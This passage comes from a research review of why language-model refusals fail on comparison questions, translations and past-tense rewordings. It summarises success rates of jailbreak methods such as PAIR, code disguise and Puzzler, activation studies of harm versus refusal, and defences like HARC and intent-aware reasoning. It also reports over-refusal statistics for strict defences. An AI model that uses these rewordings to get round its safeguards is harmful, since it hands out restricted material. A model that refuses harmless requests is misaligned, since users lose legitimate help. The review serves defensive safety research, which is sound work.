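These rates need careful reading because the same OpenAI moderation tool selected the harmful texts and judged the answers. A faithful translation of a flagged text would probably be flagged too, so for translation the test mainly measures whether the model complied. Whether it should have complied is debatable. Chu and colleagues point to a professional code under which translators must refuse material that could harm the public interest, but police officers and moderators need translations of threats, and the user already has the text. GPT-5.2's higher rate might reflect a decision to serve such users, a weaker safeguard or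 both.

In a translation request, the user supplies the harmful material, whereas a contrastive question draws it from the model. A pupil who pastes in the answer sheet and asks for it in Welsh already has 5/6, but one who asks how the right answer differs from 2/5 gets 5/6 from the assistant. In a smaller test with hateful texts, Chu and colleagues found that four of six older models gave more harmful answers when told to rely only on the supplied text than when they could also use their own knowledge. Models thus seem less likely to produce harmful material from their own knowledge than from text a user supplies. Contrastive questions worked even though they rely on the model's knowledge, where refusals should be more likely, so a high success rate for translation doesn't explain why they worked.

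The researchers also asked the six older models to translate 94 hateful texts, with or without an instruction to check first whether the text was safe. With the instruction, the share that GPT-3.5 Turbo translated fell from practically all to 28%, and the share for each of the other five models fell below 5%. The models could evidently recognise the harm but didn't always act on it unprompted. The instruction may also have worked as a hint that the user wanted a refusal.

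Adding a related document to a prompt can make a model's answers less safe even when the task stays the same. For *LongSafety*, Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,543 risky instructions to accompany documents on related subjects, which averaged 5,424 words. Adding the document lowered the share of safe answers for all 16 models tested. The share fell from 74% to 40% for GPT-4o and from 74% to 13% for Llama-3.1-8B.

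Part of this drop comes from the scoring. With the document, each model answered twice, once with the instruction before the document and once with it after, and both answers had to be safe. Without the document, each model answered only once. If the document had no effect and the two results were independent, GPT-4o would have answered safely both times in 54% of cases and Llama-3.1-8B in 55%. Their actual results were lower, so the document did make them less safe. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the same calculation gives 81%, close to its actual 78%, so the stricter test may explain most of its drop.

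Lu and colleagues found the most problems in open-ended writing and brainstorming, while Chu and colleagues found the most in translation and summarising. The two teams used different materials and judges. There is no agreed ranking of tasks by risk, so a developer would have to test each one.

### How a comparison differs from a rewording

Translating a request doesn't change what the user is asking for, but turning it into a comparison adds something. The pupil who asks how the right answer to question 4 differs from 2/5 also wants a mistake explained, and the assistant can use other fractions to explain it without breaking the rule. If the pupil asked only for the answer, the assistant couldn't fully respond within the rule.

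The two requests therefore meet neither of Broomfield and colleagues' conditions for equivalence. They don't mean the same thing, and the assistant must refuse only the plain request, so it can consistently refuse that one and answer the other. Refusing both would be safe but would make the assistant a worse tutor.

The school needs a rule about information. If the assistant withholds 5/6 from a pupil who asks for it directly, its answers to other questions should not state 5/6 or make it easy to work out. This rule works whether or not two questions mean the same thing. The tests of contrastive questions in effect applied this rule. The rule is harder to apply to dual-use requests, where there may be no single fact to withhold.

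Questions about the past are a borderline case. Suppose a pupil asks what answer last year's class gave to question 4. Replying with 5/6 breaks the rule if the school uses the same quiz every year but is harmless if it writes a new one each time, and the assistant can't tell which is true from the wording of the question. Historians also have good reasons to ask how people committed crimes, and a short factual account would often satisfy them without giving a reader usable instructions. A model that refused all questions about the past would make the same mistake as a tutor who refused all comparisons.

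### Which changes does refusal survive?

GPT-4o is the only model that researchers have tested with all the main changes of wording. The next table lists its results, including those for contrastive questions from the previous section. Results from a single try give the fairest comparison, because the number of tries varied from 2 to about 1,000.

| Change to the request | Harmful answer to a single question | Harmful answer within several tries |
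|---|---|---|
| None | 0% to 2% | 3% (100 tries) |
| Paraphrase | 2% | 67% (about 1,000 questions) |
| Natural question on the same subject | 4% | 89% (about 1,000 questions) |
| Future tense | not reported | 61% (20 questions) |
| Past tense | 57% | 88% (20 questions) |
| Comparison | 60% (estimate) | 73% (2 questions) |

The studies used different judges and partly different requests, so the small gap between the past tense and comparison is not meaningful. The gap between 4% and 57% is too large to dismiss for that reason. GPT-4o nearly always kept refusing when a request was repeated or paraphrased once, but it complied more than half the time when the request was phrased as a question about history or a comparison. The 3% for repetition also suggests that repeating a request, which worked on half of one set of requests with Llama-2-7B, is much less effective on some newer models.

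The changes that worked best turned the request into something people often have legitimate reasons to ask for, such as an account of the past, an explanation of a difference or a translation. Paraphrases left the request looking like one for help with something harmful. The future tense doesn't fit this pattern neatly, because it worked fairly well on GPT-4o but hardly at all on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

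A model's resistance to one change also doesn't reliably predict its resistance to another. Llama 3 was the most resistant model tested on harmful text supplied by users, but its close successor, Llama-3.1-8B, disclosed harmful material in answer to 67% of contrastive questions. There are published results on user-supplied harmful text for two models from late 2025, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, but these results don't show how the models would respond to comparative questions.

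## Why does refusal fail on questions that ask for a comparison?

Nobody has established the cause. The most likely explanation has two parts: refusal training probably contains few harmful requests phrased as comparisons, and helpfulness training pushes a model to answer both sides. Research on models' internal workings has also found that a model can internally represent a request as harmful and still answer it. None of that research used contrastive questions, so applying it to them is an inference.

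### Four explanations

Two of the explanations come from Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, who asked why safety training fails in general.

"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" calls one cause of failure mismatched generalisation. A model learns from a vast range of text, then from a much smaller set of safety examples. It therefore understands many kinds of request that the safety examples never covered, and it may answer these as if it had no safety training. The paper's clearest example is Base64, an encoding that makes ordinary text look like random letters. GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 could read it, but their safety training had probably never included it. If the same thing happens with comparisons, adding contrastive questions to the training data should repair the failure.

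The other explanation is that the model's objectives compete. Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and on some requests these aims conflict. In the school quiz, a full comparison would be helpful, but the school's rule forbids it. If this explanation is right, models should disclose more when the pull to complete the task is stronger.

A third possibility is that the model makes one decision about the whole request, so a harmless half can hide a harmful one. If so, judging the halves separately should help. Finally, refusal may fail because the model is capable enough to work out what belongs on the restricted side of the comparison and write it, in which case larger models should fail more often.

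Wei and colleagues tested their two ideas by using them to design new attacks. These attacks succeeded on more than 96% of the harmful requests tested, including all 32 in a set drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety tests. The ideas are therefore useful for finding weaknesses, but an attack can succeed for a reason other than the one that inspired it. Their control experiments are more convincing. When they changed one attack's instructions so that they no longer discouraged a refusal, GPT-4 stopped giving restricted answers. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls the two ideas a prominent hypothesis and the reasons for such failures "insufficiently understood".

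### How well do the predictions hold up?

There is good evidence that refusal can fail to carry over to a new form of request, a problem called **mismatched generalisation**. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, learned to refuse harmful questions in the past tense only after researchers added some to its training data. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B further on harmful requests paired with refusals, then tested it with several older methods of getting around refusals. The new refusals carried over to persuasive rewording in ordinary English, whose success rate fell from 66% to 4%, but not to requests disguised as computer code, whose success rate rose from 35% to 46%. Qwen-2.5-7B showed the same pattern.

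Refusal may fail on comparisons because the model has learned to answer them in full. People often ask for comparisons, and training for helpfulness presumably includes many of them, nearly all with full answers. On this view, the training data lacks only the harmful comparisons. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) similarly argues that safety training tends to overfit to the patterns in its examples.

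If adding refusal examples fixed the problem, that would support the explanation that the model lacked such examples, but it wouldn't prove it, because extra refusals also make a model more cautious overall. A better test would be to train a model to refuse harmful comparisons about some subjects and test it on others, while checking that it still answers harmless comparisons. If the model was only missing examples, it should improve on the new subjects without becoming less helpful.

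**Competing objectives.** Strengthening the safety objective reduces disclosure. Contrastive questions succeeded less often when the models had a safety system prompt, and several models mostly stopped translating hateful texts when told to check them first. These results fit the explanation, but a safety reminder might also help a model recognise a kind of harm that its training had not covered.

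The prediction is that a model will leak a restricted item more often when the task needs it more, but nobody seems to have varied that need for contrastive questions. A clean test would do so while keeping the restricted item the same. For example, students could ask the study assistant either how the right answer to question 4 differs from 2/5 or which mistake produces 2/5. Only the first question requires the assistant to disclose 5/6 to answer fully, so it should cause more leaks if the prediction is right.

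Wei and colleagues suggest that once a model has begun to comply, its training to predict text favours continuing, because abrupt reversals are rare in ordinary writing. This tendency could also weaken refusal on comparisons, which can begin with the harmless side, so that the answer is well under way before it reaches the restricted side. That would explain why answers to contrastive questions so often mix permitted and restricted material.

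Suppose the study assistant rates each part of a request from 0 (allowed) to 1 (forbidden), combines the ratings into one, and refuses if the result is 0.5 or more. Explaining the mistake behind 2/5 rates 0, and stating the answer to question 4 rates 0.8. If the assistant averages the two ratings, the request gets 0.4 and the assistant answers it. If it uses the higher rating, the request gets 0.8 and the assistant refuses. A single verdict on the whole request is therefore a problem only if harmless parts can lower the overall rating.

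Sachdeva and colleagues found that instructions to break a request down and identify its intent cut the success rate by about 93%, whereas the safety system prompt cut it by about 40%. Examining the parts seems to help, but the instructions also told the model to reject harmful requests, which strengthened the safety side. Splitting a request also makes its harmful half more like the plain harmful requests the model has already learned to refuse, so mismatched generalisation would predict the same improvement.

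Within each family, the larger model tended to do worse on contrastive questions. Chua and colleagues also found that larger models complied more with requests designed to get around refusals. Before any extra training, disguising requests as code succeeded 35% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B and 69% of the time on the 70B version. They attribute this to larger models understanding such prompts better. That makes sense for code, but even a small model can understand a comparison in plain English. For contrastive questions, the ability to write a full and specific answer may matter more.

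Across model families, size is a poor guide to how often a model answers harmful requests. In *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, Dai and Patel (2026) gave four models 1,404 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest, answered 34% of them, compared with 10% for GPT-OSS-20B and 16% and 22% for two models of about 31 billion parameters. The results show how much training can outweigh size, though they come from plain requests, which test something different from contrastive questions.

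Capability may not be a separate explanation. Wei and colleagues expect larger models to do worse under mismatched generalisation, because scale gives a model new abilities that its safety training may not cover. They argue that scale won't resolve competing objectives either, because that problem comes from what the training rewards. They recommend making safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model they protect.

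The table shows how far the predictions overlap.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Why another explanation could predict the same |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatched generalisation | Adding contrastive questions to the training data repairs the failure | The added examples also reward safety more heavily, which would help with competing objectives |
| Competing objectives | A stronger pull to complete the task increases disclosure | More capable models may follow instructions more fully |
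| Single verdict | Judging the parts separately helps | Each part looks more like the requests in the existing safety training |
| Greater capability | Larger models fail more | Abilities may outgrow the safety training, as mismatched generalisation implies |

The explanations are therefore hard to distinguish using success rates alone. Measurements inside the model could help, because they can show whether it detected the harm in a request it then answers.

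### What is a direction in activation space?

A language model turns each token in a prompt (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers, called activations, which it revises layer by layer. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and uses 4,096 numbers per token. Just as two numbers can mark a point on a map, these 4,096 numbers mark a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions.

Researchers look for places in this space that correspond to a concept. The usual method is to run the model on prompts that have some property, such as being harmful, and on prompts that don't, and then to subtract one average from the other:

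$$v_{\text{harm}} = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}.$$

The result is a direction that points from the average harmless prompt to the average harmful one. If each prompt were represented by only two numbers, the averages might be (5, 2) for harmful prompts and (1, 2) for harmless ones. The direction would then be (4, 0), because the averages differ only in the first number.

Researchers usually compare two directions by taking the cosine of the angle between them. A cosine of 1 means they point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles and thus unrelated.

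A direction might correlate with a concept without affecting what the model does. Researchers can test this by adding the direction to the activations while the model is running, which they call steering, and checking whether the output changes.

### Can a model register harm without refusing?

Harmfulness and refusal are hard to tell apart in a model that behaves well, since it refuses nearly everything harmful and little else. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) therefore studied the mistakes of three older models, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B. They collected harmful requests each model had answered and harmless ones it had refused.

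They recorded activations at two points in the prompt: the last token of the user's request, and the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the markers that show that the user's turn is over. At each point, they calculated the average activations for two groups that the model had handled correctly, refused harmful requests and accepted harmless ones. They then scored each mistake by which average it was closer to:

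$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{accepted harmless}}).$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations for the request, and a positive score means that it lies closer to the refused harmful requests.

When the model would answer a harmful request or refuse a harmless one, its activations at the end of the user's request mostly grouped with those for requests that were equally harmful or harmless. After the markers, they grouped with those for requests that got the same response. The activations therefore seem to reflect harmfulness at the end of the request and, a few tokens later, whether the model will refuse. If the study assistant worked like this, its activations at the end of a pupil's question could reflect that the pupil wanted a quiz answer, and a few tokens later they could still reflect a decision to reply.

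Zhao and colleagues next calculated a direction for harmfulness from the earlier point and one for refusal from the later point. In Llama-2-7B, the cosine between the two directions was only about 0.1, while the activations of refused requests had an average cosine of 0.57 with the refusal direction. Adding either direction to harmless requests could make the models refuse them. In Llama-3-8B, the harmfulness direction produced refusal rates of up to 94% and the refusal direction up to 100%, but the harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect on the other two models.

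The harmfulness and refusal directions can both cause refusals, so the researchers needed a task in which their effects would differ. In the reply-inversion test, they followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, and the model had to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. A harmless request should get a "No", which is also a typical word for a refusal. When the researchers added the harmfulness direction, the models began to answer "Certainly" instead, as though the request had become harmful. When they added the refusal direction, the answer generally stayed "No". This is the best evidence in the study that the two directions do different things, because it shows an effect on the model's judgement rather than a resemblance between activations.

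They also used the score at the end of the request, averaged over the layers, as a simple test of whether the model had detected harm. The table shows how often this score was right about requests the model handled wrongly.

| What the model did wrong | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered a plain harmful request | 94% | 59% | 55% |
| Answered a harmful request with persuasive wording | 42% | 65% | 75% |
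| Answered a harmful request inside a ready-made template | 100% | 100% | 54% |
| Answered a harmful request with an added string of characters | 100% | 91% | 100% |
| Refused a harmless request | 100% | 79% | 92% |

Many of the harmful answers thus came from models that had registered the harm, though some of the scores are little better than chance. Persuasive wording is probably the closest of these methods to a contrastive question, since both use natural language and give the request an acceptable purpose. Successful persuasive requests also registered internally as harmless more often than those using most of the other methods, at between 25% and 58% depending on the model. If contrastive questions work similarly, some would succeed because the model doesn't register the harm, and others because it registers the harm but doesn't refuse.

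The last row shows that when the models refused harmless requests, their internal score usually classed those requests as harmless. This fits the idea that over-refusal and disclosure share a cause in the step from recognising harm to refusing.

Zhao and colleagues also found that the harmfulness direction varied more between types of harm than the refusal direction did. If a comparison weakens some of these harmfulness signals more than others, that might help explain why contrastive questions succeeded far more often for fraud than for physical harm, but nobody seems to have tested this.

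*Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (2025) offers further evidence that a model's activations can mark a request as harmful even when the model answers it. Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues trained a small network to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones using Llama-3.1-8B's final-layer activations. Given a random harmful prompt and a random harmless one, the network would rate the harmful one higher about 98% of the time. It also flagged many disguised harmful requests that Llama answered. All the prompts came from one dataset, so the network may have partly learned patterns specific to that dataset.

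The result also doesn't show that the model uses this information. In the same study, prompts with and without one sentence asking for step-by-step reasoning produced activations that were just as easy to separate. Each prompt produces thousands of activation values, so almost any consistent difference between prompts is detectable. The steering experiments are stronger evidence because they changed what the models did.

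### What does refusal respond to?

If a model can register harm without refusing, its refusals must depend on only part of what it registers. Reblitz-Richardson (2026) tried to identify that part in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*. The main experiment used OLMo-3-7B, an open model, and 42 pairs of closely matched requests that called for opposite moral judgements.

The experiment copied activations from one request in a pair to the other and measured how much the model's moral judgement and its tendency to refuse changed. It then limited the copy to a small number of directions that distinguish moral from neutral text. With three directions, the copy reproduced 46% of the full effect on moral judgement and 27% of the full effect on refusal. With 16, it reproduced 66% of the effect on moral judgement but only 24% of the effect on refusal. A single direction for harm reproduced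 33% of the effect on refusal. Refusal in this model seems to depend on a fairly simple signal of harm and to depend little on the wider moral content that informs the model's judgements.

About 76% of the influence on refusal lay outside the 16 moral directions. The harm signal itself lies mostly outside those directions, so this share would be high even if refusal depended entirely on that signal. The figure therefore doesn't mean that refusal ignores 76% of what the model knows about harm.

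The result is tentative. The paper is a single-author preprint, and with only 42 pairs, the overall difference between judgement and refusal is within the margin of error. OLMo-3-7B also may not be typical, since it refused only about 17% of the most severe requests in one test.

In Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, the moral directions reproduced 85% of the effect on refusals and 79% of the effect on judgements, so its refusals seem to draw on wider moral content. Yet it did worse on contrastive questions than the other small open models. A narrow harm signal therefore can't fully explain the weakness, and widening what refusal responds to may not be enough to fix it.

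### Can training tie refusal to recognition?

The studies discussed so far measured activations in the prompt. Chua and colleagues also averaged them over the first 32 tokens of the answer. They examined three kinds of successful attack on Llama-3.1-8B: persona prompts, automatic rewrites of the request, and requests disguised as code. The persona prompts activated the harmfulness direction but not the refusal direction, and the code prompts activated neither.

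The rewritten prompts activated the refusal direction but not the harmfulness direction, yet the model answered them. Activity along the refusal direction evidently doesn't guarantee a refusal.

Once the model began to answer, the harm signal returned strongly for the persona and rewritten prompts and more weakly for code. Chua and colleagues conclude that the model often detects the harm in its answer too late to change its response. The study assistant could fail in the same way if it treats the pupil's question as ordinary teaching and detects a problem only as it writes 5/6.

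Their proposed remedy, HARC, trains a model so that harmful requests activate both directions and harmless requests activate neither. Let $p_{\text{harm}}$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$ be the cosines between the activations and the two directions, and let $m$ be a target value. The penalties are

$$L_{\text{harmful}} = \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{ref}}),$$

$$L_{\text{harmless}} = \max(0,\, p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, p_{\text{ref}}).$$

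For a harmful request, the penalty is zero only when both cosines reach the target. The same penalties apply to the first 32 tokens of the answer. Another term rewards explicit refusals of harmful requests, and a final term keeps answers to harmless requests close to the original model's.

Each penalty in Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling adds separate terms for the harmfulness and refusal directions. Training strengthens both signals on the same requests but doesn't directly make one trigger the other, despite the word "Coupling" in the method's name. However, the two directions did become more alike in the trained layers.

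The next table compares HARC with the original models and with ordinary training on the same harmful requests and refusals. The attack success rate is an average over four methods, and the over-refusal figures come from the XSTest and CoCoNot collections.

| Model and training | Attack success rate | Over-refusal, XSTest | Over-refusal, CoCoNot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 43% | 11% | 7% |
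| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary refusal training | 16% | 24% | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HARC | 9% | 4% | 8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, original | 63% | 9% | 9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, ordinary refusal training | 26% | 34% | 41% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, HARC | 13% | 3% | 4% |

HARC reduced the success rate more than ordinary refusal training did, without the sharp rise in over-refusal that ordinary training caused. General ability hardly changed. But some of the benefit may not come from the two directions. The ordinary training also lacked the term that keeps harmless answers close to the original, and that term could explain much of the difference in over-refusal.

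HARC was much less effective against code prompts. The attack success rate fell from 35% to 29% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 42% to 34% on Qwen-2.5-7B. Chua and colleagues explain that HARC amplifies an existing harm signal, and the code prompts barely produce one. The effect was larger on Llama-3.1-70B, where the rate fell from 69% to 24%. They didn't test HARC against attackers who know how it works and design requests to avoid it.

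They also didn't test HARC on contrastive questions. HARC should help if a comparison produces a harm signal in the prompt. If the signal appears only in the answer, the 32-token limit could be a problem, because 32 tokens are roughly two dozen words and the answer may discuss the harmless side for longer than that. HARC also teaches the model to refuse, which wouldn't help the pupil who asks about 2/5.

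### Does harmless material lower a model's guard?

A contrastive question puts a harmless task beside a harmful one, and the harmless task might make the model more cooperative in general. Dai and Patel's main experiment tested a related idea. They gave models conversations in which an assistant had already answered a number of harmless requests and a number of harmful ones, and the last message was a new harmful request. They changed one number at a time to measure the effect of the harmless examples alone.

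They described the chance $P$ that the model would comply with the final request by

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\log(N_h+1) + \beta_2\log(N_b+1),$$

where $N_h$ and $N_b$ are the numbers of harmful and harmless examples. A positive $\beta_2$ means that harmless examples make the model more likely to comply, and a negative one means that they make it less likely.

Harmless examples lowered the odds of compliance for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-31B, with $\beta_2$ at about −0.18 and −0.20. Assuming natural logarithms, going from no harmless examples to 31 would cut the odds by about 46% and 50% respectively. OLMo-3.1-32B showed no clear effect. For GPT-OSS-20B, $\beta_2$ was 0.03, so the same change would raise the odds by about 12%. Dai and Patel suggest that harmless examples remind some models of the role of a helpful and harmless assistant.

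The effect also depended on the stage of training. An earlier version of OLMo-3.1-32B, which had been through supervised fine-tuning only, had a $\beta_2$ of 0.09, equivalent to a rise of about 38% in the odds. The effect disappeared after preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Supervised fine-tuning may have taught this model to cooperate in general, even with harmful requests, and preference optimisation may have taught it to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Earlier versions were available for only one family of models, so the result may not hold for others.

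Llama-3.1-8B is useful for understanding contrastive questions because it was tested in both studies. When Dai and Patel put harmless requests in earlier turns, the model became less likely to comply with a plainly harmful final request. Yet it answered most contrastive questions harmfully, so the mere presence of harmless material is unlikely to explain its failures. Unlike Dai and Patel's prompts, a contrastive question combines harmless and harmful material in a single task, and the model can't finish the task without dealing with both. This is indirect evidence that competing objectives contribute to the failures.

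### What would activations show for a comparison?

None of the four studies of activations included contrastive questions, and Sachdeva and colleagues measured only the models' answers. Someone with access to an open model could fill this gap by recording its activations at the end of a contrastive question and again where the answer starts to discuss the restricted side.

If the harm signal is already present at the end of the question, the model recognizes the harm but fails to refuse, and a method like HARC is a reasonable remedy. If the signal appears only when the model starts on the restricted side of the comparison, the model needs to learn to change course in the middle of an answer. The study assistant, for example, could switch to 1/4 + 1/5 before it writes 5/6. If no signal appears at all, such methods have nothing to strengthen, and the model would first have to learn from examples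 that a comparison can reveal the same information as a direct answer.

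## Does reasoning about intent before answering help?

Reasoning about intent helped a great deal in what seems to be the only study to test it on contrastive questions. Sachdeva and colleagues instructed models to analyse each request before answering, and the attack success rate fell from 57% to 4% with one set of instructions and 3% with another. Both sets also told the models to refuse when in doubt, and the study doesn't appear to report whether the models still answered harmless comparisons. Other researchers have trained models to reason about what a user wants, with mostly good results against other attacks, but a model can recognise harm in its reasoning and still answer.

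### Two ways to analyse a request

Sachdeva and colleagues call their first defence Intent-Aware CoT (chain of thought). The model splits the request into parts and checks whether any part adds a harmful aim to the harmless one. It then considers whether an answer could lead to harm. If it finds a harmful aim or a risk of misuse, it must refuse.

The second defence, Reverse Thinking CoT, has the model start from the reply it might give and work out what someone could do with it. If the reply could enable harm, even in an unusual case, the model must refuse, however the user phrased the request.

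When the pupil asks how the right answer to question 4 differs from 2/5, the first defence would have the study assistant separate explaining the mistake from stating the right answer, and look for a bad aim behind either part. There may not be one, since an honest pupil can ask this question. The second defence, reverse thinking, would have the assistant imagine a reply containing 5/6 and see that the pupil could copy it into the quiz. This suits the school's rule better, because the rule is about what the answer reveals. But both defences lead to a refusal, so the pupil learns nothing about fractions.

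### How the older defences compare

The study tested seven existing defences on the same contrastive questions. The table gives the attack success rate against each defence, averaged over the three collections of requests. The four open models are Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Phi-3-mini.

| Defence | How it works | Four open models | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 54% | 73% |
| Perplexity filter | Blocks improbable text | 54% | 73% |
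| Paraphrase | Rewords the request first | 41% | 53% |
| Safety system prompt | Adds standing instructions to be safe | 32% | 43% |
| Self-Reminder | Wraps the request in a reminder to be responsible | 31% | 35% |
| In-context defence | Shows the model examples of refusals | 24% | 51% |
| SafeDecoding | Changes how the model picks its words | 22% | not tested |
| SmoothLLM | Tries several randomly altered copies of the request and rejects it if the model refuses most of them | 10% | not tested |
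| Intent-Aware CoT | Looks for a harmful aim in each part | 5% | 0% |
| Reverse Thinking CoT | Works back from what an answer would enable | 4% | 1% |

The perplexity filter changed nothing. Perplexity measures how improbable a language model finds a text:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right),$$

where $N$ is the number of tokens and $p$ is the probability the model gives to each token after the ones before it. Random-looking strings, such as those GCG adds to a request, have a high perplexity. A contrastive question is ordinary English, so it passes.

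Sachdeva and colleagues report that SafeDecoding cut the success rate by about 58%, SmoothLLM by 81%, Intent-Aware CoT by 93% and Reverse Thinking CoT by 95%. The figures for the two new CoT defences include GPT-4o, on which the other two defences didn't run. On the four open models alone, the CoT defences cut the rate by about 91% and 93%, which makes their lead over SmoothLLM slightly smaller.

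The new defences also weren't the most effective on every model. On Llama-3.1-8B, SmoothLLM stopped every contrastive question, while the new defences let through 5% and 3%. On Phi-3-mini, showing the model some refusals reduced the rate to 11%, compared with 13% for Intent-Aware CoT. However, SmoothLLM scrambles requests, which can remove information the model needs to answer harmless ones well.

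With Intent-Aware CoT, 30 of the 750 answers were still harmful, including 19 from Phi-3-mini. With Reverse Thinking CoT, 23 were harmful, including 10 from Llama-2-7B and 7 from Phi-3-mini. A difference of seven answers could easily be chance, so the study doesn't establish which method is better. GPT-4o's 0% is also uncertain, because a model that failed 2% of the time would still get through 150 questions without a failure about once in 20 tests.

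### Did the instructions give away the test?

Under the Intent-Aware instructions, the model must look for a harmful aim that contrasts with a safe one, and must not supply the opposing content. The contrastive questions test whether it supplies that content. The models may therefore have been following a specific ban, in which case the results would be weak evidence on whether reasoning helps with forms of request that the researchers hadn't thought of.

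Two other results suggest that the improvement didn't come only from mentioning contrasts in the instructions. The Reverse Thinking instructions don't mention them, yet they worked just as well. Both defences also helped against other attacks. On Gemma-2-9B, Intent-Aware CoT cut the average success rate of plain requests and six older methods from about 14% to 3%, and Reverse Thinking CoT cut it to 2%.

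All of the remaining 3% came from one method, Puzzler, which gives the model clues to a harmful request without stating its aim. Puzzler succeeded 21% of the time with no defence and 20% with Intent-Aware CoT. Reverse Thinking CoT roughly halved its success, to 11%. Sachdeva and colleagues suspect that Gemma-2 had seen few prompts of this kind in training. It also makes sense that looking for a harmful aim works badly when the user only hints at one, whereas the answer is harmful either way.

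The study doesn't appear to test an attack designed to get around the new defences. Someone who knew the instructions could look for questions that the model would analyse and still approve.

A bigger gap is that the researchers didn't test Reverse Thinking CoT on harmless questions, such as the safe ones in XSTest. The method has the model refuse if its answer poses any risk of misuse, but many useful answers pose some risk. A guide to telling honey fungi from deadly skullcaps could help a poisoner, and a lesson on fraudulent email could help a fraudster. Without a test on harmless questions, it is unclear how much of the 93% or 95% came from better judgement and how much from refusing more.

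The strict rules about refusing may also have contributed to the effect. The safety system prompt and Self-Reminder had much smaller effects, but their rules may have been milder. Giving a model the strict rules without the analysis would separate the effect of the rules from that of the analysis.

Three of the models took only 24 to 43 seconds to process 50 questions on one graphics card, or less than a second per question. The software can process many questions at once, and if it did so here, a single user would wait longer than this average for an answer.

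### Deliberative alignment

A developer can also train a model to reason about safety without special instructions. OpenAI did this with deliberative alignment, a variant of refusal training that taught o1 and o3 to recall the written policy as they reasoned.

A study assistant trained this way might reason, "The pupil wants the answer to question 4, and under the rule I can't reveal it." One advantage over guessing at intent is that the written rule applies to honest and dishonest pupils alike. But the assistant still has to recognize that the rule applies. If none of the training questions were comparisons, it might recall the rule correctly and still treat a question about 2/5 as only a question about a mistake.

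Past-tense phrasing also got around refusals in the first reasoning models. Andriushchenko and Flammarion rewrote harmful requests in the past tense and tried them on o1-mini and o1-preview, two models from 2024 whose reasoning OpenAI had trained on its usage policies. Within 20 tries, 84% of the requests succeeded on o1-mini and 78% on o1-preview, compared with 3% and 2% for direct requests. The rate for GPT-4o, which doesn't reason first, was 88%. Under a stricter judge, the rates were 50% for both reasoning models and 65% for GPT-4o.

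In the successful cases, the reasoning summaries that OpenAI shows users indicate that the model often recognized that the question might be harmful, but wrongly decided to answer because the question was about history.

The answers were often less useful to someone with bad intentions than the success rates suggest. For example, a model asked to write a harmful article might give general advice on writing articles instead. But a filter that OpenAI had placed in front of these models blocked 27% of the past-tense requests, so the models might have done worse without it. OpenAI has since replaced both models, and these rates shouldn't be applied to their successors.

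### Training a model to state the user's intent

Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025), in *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs*, trained models to write down what the user wants before replying. They paired 100 disguised harmful requests with their plain versions. A larger model, DeepSeek-V3, used both versions to write an explanation of what the user really wanted, followed by a safe reply. For Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, the researchers added 500 ordinary requests with explanations and helpful replies. They used a higher proportion of ordinary requests for GPT-4.1-mini. They did not label requests as harmful or harmless in the explanations, because a wrong label could lead directly to a wrong refusal.

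The table shows how often PAIR, an attack that repeatedly rewrites a request, succeeded against four versions of each model.

| Model | No defence | Prompted to analyse intent | Extra refusal training | Trained to state intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 88% | 32% | 98% | 19% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99% | 89% | 100% | 22% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 98% | 60% | 96% | 40% |

The second column gives reason for caution about prompt-only defences. Asking a model to analyse intent helped Llama-3.1-8B a lot and Qwen-2.5-7B very little. Sachdeva and colleagues used different instructions, but their results might also look worse against someone who kept rewriting the question.

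Extra refusal training didn't help against PAIR, while training on intent did. This isn't quite a fair comparison, because the refusal training used plain harmful requests and the intent training used disguised ones. Some of the intent training's benefit may have come from the disguised examples.

A further experiment gives better evidence that the explanations matter. Yeo and colleagues took PAIR prompts that had fully succeeded on the original models and added the explanations that the trained models had written. Far fewer of the prompts then worked on the original Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini, which had received no new training. Qwen-2.5-7B improved less, perhaps because it was originally less likely to refuse harmful requests.

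The training had modest side effects. Llama-3.1-8B lost about 5 percentage points on a test of science questions, but no other accuracy score changed by more than about 2 points. Trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini refused fewer harmless XSTest questions than the originals. The training gives less protection against attackers who can download the model and alter its activations, though altering them also made the model's answers less accurate. For example, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on questions about hazardous biology fell from 70% to 61%.

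The results may not carry over to contrastive questions, because Yeo and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if a judge model rated the answer 10 out of 10 for harm, a threshold that could miss most of the mixed answers these questions produce.

### Looking for disguises and weighing two readings

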